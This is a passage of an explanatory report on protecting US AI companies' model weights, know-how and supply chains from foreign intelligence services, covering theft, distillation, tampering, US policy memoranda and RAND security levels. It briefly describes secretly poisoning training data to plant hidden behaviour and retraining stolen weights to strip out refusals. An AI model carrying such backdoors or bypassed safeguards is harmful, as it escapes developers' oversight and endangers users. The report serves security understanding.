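# Protecting AI intellectual property and supply chains from foreign intelligence threats

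## What could a foreign intelligence service steal from the AI industry, or sabotage?

A foreign government might want an artificial intelligence (AI) company's trained models, its methods for building them, and the chips and data centres that run them. It can steal some of these, copy a model by querying it, corrupt the equipment and code that a rival depends on, or buy its way into a position of influence. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, protection depends partly on the companies and partly on laws that Congress mostly wrote with other industries in mind, including espionage statutes, export controls and reviews of foreign investment.

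Governments use counterintelligence to detect and defeat spying, recruitment and sabotage by foreign intelligence services. It traditionally focused on the government's own secrets, but in AI, private companies hold nearly all of the valuable material. One of the most important of these companies, Anthropic, was founded only in 2021.

### The assets

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. The developer sets the weights through training, in which a program runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the outputs. Anyone with the file and enough hardware and software can run the model or retrain it, for instance to remove its refusals to help with hacking. The most valuable weights belong to frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time. Some developers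 publish their weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal these open-weight models. RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of weights on a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model, such as how to arrange its parts, what mixture of data to use, and which promising ideas turned out not to work. Developers keep them in code, internal documents and employees' memories. Some would take a thief months to reconstruct from stolen code, while others are simple enough to explain in one conversation.

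Some training data is public text, which a rival can collect without stealing anything. The more sensitive data is material that developers buy or commission from experts, and records of what users typed. A foreign service might want the user records for reasons unrelated to AI, since people tell chatbots about their work, their health and their employers' plans.

Chips are different because stealing one does not let the thief make another. A government short of advanced AI chips has to obtain them in bulk, so smuggling matters more than copying. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, pointed to trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Spies can, however, copy chip designs and manufacturing methods.

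The chips are in data centres, where an intruder could access a model's weights while it is running, or attack the power and cooling. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so an attack on a single site could put a large investment at risk.

Every developer also relies on software that other people wrote, such as operating systems, chip drivers, and open-source libraries, some of them maintained by a handful of volunteers. A flaw planted in one of these dependencies can reach many companies at once, including those with excellent security.

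Instead of breaking in, a foreign service can recruit, pay, deceive or threaten an engineer who has legitimate access, or send its own candidate to apply for the job. It could also go through executives, contractors or relatives.

### Four kinds of threat

Theft is the most familiar threat. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets from the company and was sentenced to prison, Marketplace reported in *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026). He needed no special technique because his job gave him access. A ruling in August 2026 partly overturned his conviction. According to Fox News, a former CIA officer told senators that the engineer then used the technology to build a company.

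A developer can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the stronger model's outputs. It can collect these outputs by sending the stronger model very large numbers of questions. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude in this way (cited in Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six China-based companies of distillation (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mahmood (2026) distinguished the "perennial methods" of espionage from methods unique to AI, and distillation is the clearest example of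 the latter.

Tampering aims to make a rival's system fail, leak or misbehave. In the best-known example, which involved ordinary software, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management tools. Thousands of customers had installed the update by the time investigators discovered the code in 2020. The same approach could give an attacker access to an AI developer's model weights. An attacker could also alter the model by secretly adding training examples that produce a hidden behaviour, or by changing the weights directly. A policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) classes both the theft and the malicious modification of weights as a "critical safety incident".

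The fourth threat is leverage, which may involve no crime. If a state-backed fund buys a tenth of a young chip-design company and receives a board seat, the fund's director can see product plans and customer lists, and can argue against a sale to the US military. A government whose companies dominate the supply of a necessary material can also gain leverage by threatening to withhold it, as China showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals. China and the United States depend on each other, though research that Stewart summarised found China more exposed to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain.

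One operation can combine several of these. The fund's director might pass on a stolen document, and a bribed engineer who copies code could also plant malicious code. The four are still worth distinguishing because the law treats them very differently. Prosecutors can charge a thief, but they can do little about a shareholder who has acted lawfully.

### What a stolen model is worth

Weights attract so much attention because they are small enough to copy quickly. In a rough calculation, a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A link that carries one gigabit (one billion bits) per second would move those eight trillion bits in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A thief who wanted to avoid notice could use a hundredth of the link's capacity and finish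 in a little over nine days. If the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, both times double.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover hardware and energy for the run and are substantially uncertain. If a run cost $500 million, each second of the 2.2-hour transfer would copy computation that cost about $60,000.

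Even this understates what the developer spent, because a lot of research comes before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. They also found that final runs took only about 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

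Stolen weights give a thief one finished model but don't explain how to build its successor. With stolen insights, the thief must still pay for a training run but may avoid much of the experimentation that came before it, and the insights remain useful for the next model and perhaps the one after. If Denain and Wu's proportions hold, the insights could be worth several times as much as the weights. However, their evidence that followers save in this way is weak. A company that learns from the frontier should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

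A stolen file of model weights is not useful by itself. Recent AI chips have about 80 to 290 gigabytes of memory each, so one copy of a one-terabyte model needs at least four of the chips with the most memory or thirteen of those with the least, plus room for the working data of each conversation. The thief also needs software that loads the weights in the right arrangement and spreads the work over the chips. Developers write much of this software themselves, so a thief who took only the weights would have to reconstruct it. That work, and any later retraining of the model, requires engineers who know how large models run.

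How far these needs protect the developer depends on what the thief wants. An intelligence service that wants a model to help a few hundred hackers or analysts could manage with a modest number of servers, which any major power can find. Offering the model to a whole economy would take far more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and a thief who hoped to serve customers on that scale would face costs of the same order. Limits on chip exports can therefore somewhat reduce the value of a theft, but they do much less against the small, secret uses that an intelligence service would probably try first.

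### The American agencies

Five parts of the US government come up often in this subject. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes, and helps secure the government's most sensitive systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads counterintelligence inside the country and investigates people who steal trade secrets for foreign powers. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA and parts of the FBI. The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment for national security risks. The Treasury also administers the rules on American investment in sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department runs the export controls on advanced chips.

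None of the five is responsible for overall security at an AI company. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Marketplace that AI companies handle technology key to defence without the security and oversight expected of a defence contractor.

### The evidence that states target AI companies

Court cases and company filings provide the best-documented evidence, and most of it concerns individuals. Besides the Google case, US authorities have accused an OpenAI engineer of planting a listening device in the company's offices, and have charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military. A charge reflects what prosecutors suspect and does not by itself establish that a foreign service gave the orders. The same caution applies to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman described as a suspected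 Chinese spy in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The company has direct knowledge of the applications but may not know who sent them. The problem extends well beyond AI developers. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs, according to a December 2026 headline in Nextgov. North Korean operatives in such schemes have often sought wages, so a false identity does not prove that an applicant is after AI models.

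AI companies have also tightened their own security. Constantin, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, wrote that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, while Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures are evidence that the companies are afraid, but their fear may come from incidents they have kept quiet, government warnings, or ordinary commercial rivalry. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that a rival's suspected distillation prompted OpenAI to tighten its security in 2025.

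Officials go further than the documents do. On 8 December 2026 the NSA stated that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people". The statement, as quoted by Lotz, named no country and described no incident. It appeared to respond to reports that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the statement left open whether the agency had asked companies to pause or narrow such work. An agency facing that sort of criticism has a reason to stress the foreign threat, but it is also better placed than almost anyone outside the companies to know whether the threat is real.

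The fullest public discussion was the House Intelligence Committee's open hearing on 21 July 2026 about threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In his opening statement, the chairman, Rick Crawford, said that China and Russia had taken advantage of American "counterintelligence vulnerabilities" and called for closer partnership with private companies (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). He added that the country must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states.

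The witnesses were more specific about AI, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, argued that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies", and that counterintelligence needed rethinking because government no longer has sole control. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the response had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies, and criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said many individual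 states were poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

These are informed judgements from people who had left government. The precedents in Defense One's account were thefts of data on military aircraft and accusations of distillation. None involved a foreign service taking a model's weights. Defense One also noted that recent executive orders on quantum computing give the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect that research, but the White House has set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

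Other official claims are weaker evidence than they seem. The FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% rise in counterintelligence arrests (Legis1, 2026), but these totals do not show how many cases concerned AI. Representative Darrell Issa told a House hearing in 2025 that theft was one reason for China's speed in AI (The Washington Times, 2025). However, that speed is poor evidence of theft, because published research, distillation and China's own engineers could all produce it.

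It can be inferred that at least one foreign service has very likely tried to steal weights or know-how from an AI company, because weights are valuable and easy to move, know-how may be worth even more, and US officials have concluded several times that China stole military technology. It is much less certain that any has succeeded, and none of the cases above shows a foreign government holding a frontier developer's unpublished weights.

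The public record would probably be thin in either case. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that does notice could lose customers and investors by announcing it, and may not know who was responsible. Intelligence agencies that learn of a theft by watching the thief would reveal their source by publishing the details, and prosecutors can usually try only people they can take into custody, with evidence they are willing to show in open court. Distillation is the partial exception, because the questions and answers pass through the developer's own servers, which keep logs. Those logs allowed Anthropic to name a company and count the exchanges.

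## What does US national security doctrine say about protecting AI?

American presidents set national security policy in memoranda, plans and strategies, which give federal agencies aims and sometimes tasks with deadlines. Four such documents, issued between October 2024 and August 2026, deal with protecting AI from foreign powers. None orders AI companies to protect their models, and the agencies' tasks differ considerably between documents.

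### The 2024 memorandum

The earliest of them is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as NSM-25, which Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI and the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Section 3.2, little more than a page long, covers foreign spying and opens with the judgement that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI research. US intelligence analysts reserve "almost certainly" for judgements they consider at least 95% likely, though a presidential memorandum need not follow their scale. The judgement is about what foreign states want, and section 3.2 contains no claim that any of them had yet taken a model.

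The memorandum lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as threats, along with "gray-zone" methods that may be legal. For example, a government might let a foreign AI company into its market only if the company shares its technology with a local partner or stores its data in the country. Biden made it US policy to protect the AI work of companies, universities and civil society from these threats, with government help "as necessary".

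He gave the agencies two tasks with deadlines. Intelligence agencies cannot follow everything, so they use a ranked list of priorities to guide what they collect. The staff of the National Security Council and the office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review that list and recommend changes to help the agencies better spot foreign intelligence threats to AI companies and related industries, such as chip design and production. A higher ranking can free analysts and collection resources for a subject that would otherwise wait.

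The Director's office also had 180 days to work with five departments to identify the "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain, meaning the points on which much of the rest depends, and to list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks. NSM-25 does not name any nodes, but obvious candidates would include a factory that makes most of the world's advanced chips or a software library that every developer uses.

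The 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump's inauguration, and the 180-day deadline on 22 April. The work therefore passed to a new administration that disliked Biden's AI policies. NSM-25 did not require the agencies to publish the results, so they could have made a list without releasing it.

In the same memorandum, Biden also declared it a national security priority to bring highly skilled foreign AI experts into the country. He asked officials to explore narrowing the criteria that trigger extra security checks on their visas, though he still required vetting. Officials who want to admit researchers faster and officials worried about insider threats will sometimes disagree about an applicant, and NSM-25 has no rule for resolving those disagreements.

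### Critical technical artifacts

NSM-25 introduced the term "critical technical artifact" for the information most worth protecting, meaning information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model's capabilities if someone other than the developer had it. Under current methods, a trained model's weights always count, and its training data and code count "in some cases". The White House acknowledged that future ways of building AI might produce different artifacts.

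The definition depends on how much a thief would save, but NSM-25 sets no figure for "substantially". Someone who steals code must still pay for a training run, so code counts only if it saves the thief enough on other costs. A large enough collection of a model's answers might also qualify, since a rival could use it for distillation, though NSM-25 does not mention that method.

Artifacts are also "usually specific to a single model" or a family of related ones. A training technique that improves any model would probably fall outside the definition, even though such techniques may be worth more to a rival than one set of weights. Biden covered this gap in his instruction to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment. He told the committee to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to critical technical artifacts or to proprietary information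 on training techniques, algorithmic improvements or hardware advances. He left the decision on each deal open.

Outside that instruction, the term had little practical effect. Developers did not have to identify their critical technical artifacts, meet any standard for protecting them, or report losing them.

### The AI Action Plan

Soon after taking office, Trump revoked the executive order on which NSM-25 rested, but he did not rescind NSM-25 itself until June 2026. Between the two decisions, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), mainly a programme for faster growth with fewer rules. In its introduction, which Chiang reproduces online, the three officials who signed it write that the country must prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing its advanced technologies. The plan consists of actions for agencies to consider. It is not formally binding on agencies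 or companies, according to *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Only one of the plan's recommendations deals directly with protecting AI companies. Under it, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would help leading developers protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other security risks. The plan sets no deadlines for this and doesn't specify what help the agencies would give.

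The plan is more demanding about the government's own facilities. It recommends new technical standards requiring data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This is roughly SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, welcomed the idea but objected that private frontier developers need such protection too. The objection is a good one wherever the government and ordinary customers use the same model, because a thief deterred by the military's defences can try to steal the copy of the weights in a commercial data centre instead.

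Other recommendations in the plan concern tampering. AI infrastructure in the United States should run on American computing products, and the energy and telecommunications systems behind it should be free of foreign adversaries' hardware and software. CAISI should check adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave. A new information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security should warn the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure about AI security threats. Thirteen months later, the administration still described this centre as something the plan "calls for", which suggests it was not yet running.

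The plan also encourages open-weight models and leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer. Encouraging open weights is compatible with protecting AI, since a developer can publish one model's weights and protect another's. Together, these positions mean that the administration treats weights as the company's property to guard or release rather than as a national secret.

### NSPM-11

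On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to protect American intellectual property and technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three days later, he replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

Commentators have read NSPM-11 in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and the memorandum together as a "more cautious, custodial stance". The readings differ because they compare NSPM-11 with different earlier policies. It puts much more emphasis than Biden's memorandum on getting AI to soldiers and analysts quickly, but it also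 involves the government more closely in AI companies' affairs than Trump did in his first year in office, when he mostly left them alone.

Section 4(c) of the memorandum is the provision on protecting companies. Trump gave the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks", and the memorandum lists six kinds of help they may include.

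Agencies may share threat intelligence with a company, such as which of its teams a foreign intelligence service is studying or which servers that service uses for its attacks. Much of this intelligence is classified, so someone at the company usually needs a security clearance to receive it. Agencies can remove the classified details from a warning so that it reaches more people, but this makes it harder to act on.

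They may also hold joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. NSPM-11 does not define "AI red-team exercises". The term could mean trying to break into a developer's network and copy the weights, or trying to make the model misbehave. Only the first would do much to test the company's defences against theft.

Help with personnel vetting may be the most valuable item because a company has no good substitute for it. An employer can check an applicant's degrees and references but cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign security ministry. The text does not specify what agencies may tell an employer, or whether an applicant rejected because of this vetting can find out why.

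Joint research is for security work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Defences against hardware tampering are a plausible example, since the agencies know more than any company about how foreign intelligence services do it. The memorandum also covers the physical and cyber security of "our Nation's data centers", a phrase broad enough to include sites that never hold a frontier model.

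Finally, Section 4(c) allows agencies to give AI companies technical support similar to what defence contractors receive, but without the duties contractors accept in return. The NSA already offers contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious sites and scanning their networks for exposed weaknesses. Contractors' duties include reporting certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

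Because a partnership "may include" these things, every item is optional for the government as well. An agency that only shared threat intelligence with one company would arguably have complied. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department, so the department's CAISI has no part in section 4(c), although the Action Plan had put it among the leaders of this work a year earlier. The FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, is an addressee but not one of the leaders of the partnerships.

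Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 directs the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, their uses, and foreign AI policies that threaten US security or competitiveness. The State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The Action Plan had already recommended gathering intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and NSPM-11 made it an order.

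Biden wanted the agencies to get better at finding spies who target American AI, while section 4(e) directs them to study rival AI. Studying rival AI can help with counterintelligence. If analysts learn that a foreign model shares unusual errors with an American one, they have reason to suspect distillation or theft. But the agencies have a limited number of people who understand AI, and time spent assessing foreign laboratories leaves those people less time to investigate spies in the United States.

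### What changed between the memoranda

The table compares the two memoranda on protection, going by their public texts.

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for AI companies | "As necessary", with no list | Partnerships with willing companies; six possible kinds of help | Kept and expanded |
| Intelligence priorities | Foreign intelligence threats to US AI | Foreign AI technologies, uses and policies | Changed |
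| Classified annex | Yes | Yes, due within 90 days | Kept |
| Critical nodes in the supply chain | List of nodes and likely attacks, due within 180 days | None | Dropped |
| Critical technical artifacts | Defined term | None | Dropped |
| Instruction to CFIUS | Consider access to artifacts, techniques and hardware advances | None | Dropped |
| Agencies' yearly progress reports to the president | For at least five years | None | Dropped |
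| Distillation | None | Named as a threat | Added |
| Help with vetting companies' staff | None | Listed | Added |

The administration's stated reasons for the change don't apply to the provisions dropped from Section 3.2. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The Section 3.2 provisions may have disappeared simply because Trump rescinded the whole document, or some may have moved into the classified annex, where a list of the supply chain's weakest points would make more sense than in public.

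The practical loss is also smaller than it might appear from the table. If the Director's office finished its list of critical nodes, the list still exists. CFIUS can still weigh access to training techniques, because its power to consider national security risks comes from statute, and Biden presented his instruction as an extension of a 2022 executive order that NSPM-11 leaves in place. Losing the yearly reports may be more serious, because without them an agency that neglects the work is less likely to have to explain itself to the president.

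### What the agencies have completed

NSPM-11 sets deadlines for eleven tasks. Four were due on 3 September 2026: an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a roadmap for computing resources, and the classified annex. The other seven, including the partnerships, were due on 3 October.

The weapons directive is the easiest to check, because the Pentagon publishes it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023. By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. The government also did not appear to have launched the planned reserve of outside AI experts who would help agencies when needed, although the memorandum only required officials to "initiate efforts" towards it by October.

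The best public evidence of the partnerships is the NSA's statement of 8 December that it was collaborating with AI companies against foreign threats. The statement shows that some form of partnership exists, but not whether it began on time or how many of the six kinds of help the companies receive. It is unclear whether the agencies completed most of the remaining tasks. They could easily have finished several of these, such as exchanging data and models across secure networks, without announcing it, and the annex is meant to be secret.

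### The 2026 Strategy

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires by law, covers a much wider field. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, noted that it was the first White House document with that title since 1995. The strategy has four general aims: to steer technological competition towards American strengths, to make the country less dependent on vulnerable technologies and suppliers, to speed up innovation, and to protect research from "foreign theft, diversion, and exploitation".

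The Strategy lists AI as one of fourteen critical technology areas, with foundation models (large general-purpose models) and AI security among its subfields. However, the section on protection mostly concerns government-funded research. Its measures include better tracking of who receives federal grants, a ban on funding basic research at high-risk entities such as companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, automated vetting of proposals, and more counterintelligence support for research centres. These measures should matter more to universities than to frontier developers, which train their models largely with private money.

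The Strategy restores two of the items that NSPM-11 dropped, in a looser form. The administration promises continuing assessments of emerging technologies, which should identify "technology-based single points of failure". These are close to Biden's critical nodes, but the assessments have no deadline or named agency in charge. The Strategy also includes plans to strengthen CFIUS and widen its reach over critical technology.

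The Strategy cites the FBI's Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team, which brings together quantum experts and security officers, as an example of security designed for a single field. It mentions no such team for AI, but one could still follow, because White House staff are to coordinate more detailed plans for each of the fourteen areas.

The Trump White House, like Biden's, wants to attract the best foreign scientists while keeping foreign intelligence services out. It also wants faster security clearances and less needless classification. Both would make it easier to warn companies about threats, but faster background checks could miss more spies unless the agencies also improve their vetting.

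### What a presidential memorandum can bind

A president can use a memorandum to tell executive agencies what to do within their existing powers and budgets. The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive can have the same legal effect as an executive order, so the document's title makes little difference. An official who ignores a memorandum risks being overruled or dismissed.

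NSM-25 and NSPM-11 end with almost identical statements of their limits. Neither takes away any authority that the law gives to an agency. Agencies must carry them out within existing law and with money that Congress has provided, so an order to develop partnerships does not fund the staff to run them. Neither gives anyone a right to enforce it in court, so a small AI company could not sue under section 4(c) if the NSA turned down its request for help.

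A memorandum also cannot, on its own, impose duties on a private company. The government would need a statute, or a regulation under one, to require every developer to protect its weights to a certain standard. A developer that declines a partnership has therefore broken no rule, which is why the word "willing" matters in NSPM-11. The classified annex does not change this, since the president can use it to direct agencies but not to give them new legal power over companies.

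The government has more influence over companies that want its business. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including a policy that no vendor may be able to disable a system the military depends on. In its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become terms in government contracts. That would affect much of the industry, because in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House. But these principles concern the systems the government uses, so unless an agency writes broader terms, a contract could secure the military's copy of a model while the company protects its commercial copy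 however it likes.

A president can cancel a predecessor's orders. NSM-25 lasted a little over nineteen months, although its yearly reports were meant to run for at least five years. Congress can make a policy more durable by writing it into law, as it did in 2025 with the rules on American investment in sensitive foreign technology. A president who wanted to abolish those rules would now need Congress to repeal them.

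## How well are model weights protected against a state?

Neither presidential memorandum required developers to protect their weights, so protection depends largely on what each company has chosen to build. The usual standard for judging it comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers identified how someone might steal a frontier model's weights, which attackers could do it, and what would stop them. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminals, but neither can reliably keep out a capable state that targets its weights.

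### RAND's five security levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted these into nine categories. Four concern ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing real credentials, breaking the system that checks permissions, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to closed networks or private communications, physical access, compromised suppliers, and human agents. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, mostly against other kinds of target.

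RAND also defined five classes of attacker by their resources and abilities. For each attack, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company. RAND used these ratings to help decide which security level each defence belongs to. Defences against attacks that only states can manage appear at level 4 or 5. Eight of the 38 attacks are in this group, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them.

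| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on monitored servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Central storage, tightly restricted access, a programme against insider threats |
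| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights encrypted in use, hardware limits on output, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The main idea at SL3 is to reduce the ways an attacker can reach the weights. Most staff need a model's answers and very few need to read the whole weights file, so a developer can limit most staff to a narrow program that runs the model without exposing the weights. This also helps against outsiders, because a hacker who steals an employee's login gets only that employee's access.

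SL4 deals with attackers who may control the computer running the model. A chip normally works on weights in readable form, so an intruder with enough control over the computer can copy them. Confidential computing hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the key only to software it has checked. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

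RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. At this level, a developer would keep all weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be one in 100 at SL3, one in 10,000 at SL4 and one in 100 million at SL5. Real layers are rarely so independent, and an attacker who stole an administrator's laptop might get through several at once.

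The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as a guide rather than a standard for certification. It also warned that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since excellent software security does not stop a bribed technician. A single rating can therefore obscure the weakest route of attack, which may matter more than the average level of security.

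### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their warnings about AI.

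Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This makes the rating less precise, but the true level could be either higher or lower, because an outside assessor can miss a company's mistakes as easily as its defences. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of the industry, also places frontier developers at roughly SL3. The best support comes from Anthropic's own publications, because the company has little to gain from understating its defences.

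Anthropic protects its more capable models under a standard called ASL-3, which it introduced in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In August 2026 it published a report on the risks from its models, including the limits of this standard. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the standard covers attacks by cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes attacks by sophisticated insiders and by states using novel chains of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

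Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, gives fuller definitions. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with resources or backing like a state's. It defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so it could include an ordinary engineer with the right permissions.

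ASL-3 may still stop a state's hackers when they try familiar methods on many companies at once. But a state that wants a particular frontier model will target its developer, and Anthropic excludes that case. Anthropic also excludes insiders, which may explain the words "just below" in the newspaper's account, because RAND's SL3 should protect against insiders.

Both risk reports list the same ten controls. Some make it harder to get in. Employees log in with physical security keys, from approved devices that run only approved programs, and administrators must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems are on separate networks and reject commands from unapproved locations, even when the credentials are valid. Other controls make it harder to take the weights out. A second employee must approve access, the network limits how fast data can leave, technical rules block copying to outside storage,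 and automated monitoring looks for unusual activity. Under SL4, hardware would enforce the limit on outgoing data, so an intruder who controlled the software could not remove the limit. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the controls are.

The theft of weights would matter even for a model that anyone can pay to use, because the thief would get the model without the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, but Fable has broader filters. Anthropic also makes heavy internal use of a stronger model that it does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objected that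 the company's weight security was still at ASL-3 although the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

### What the companies have promised

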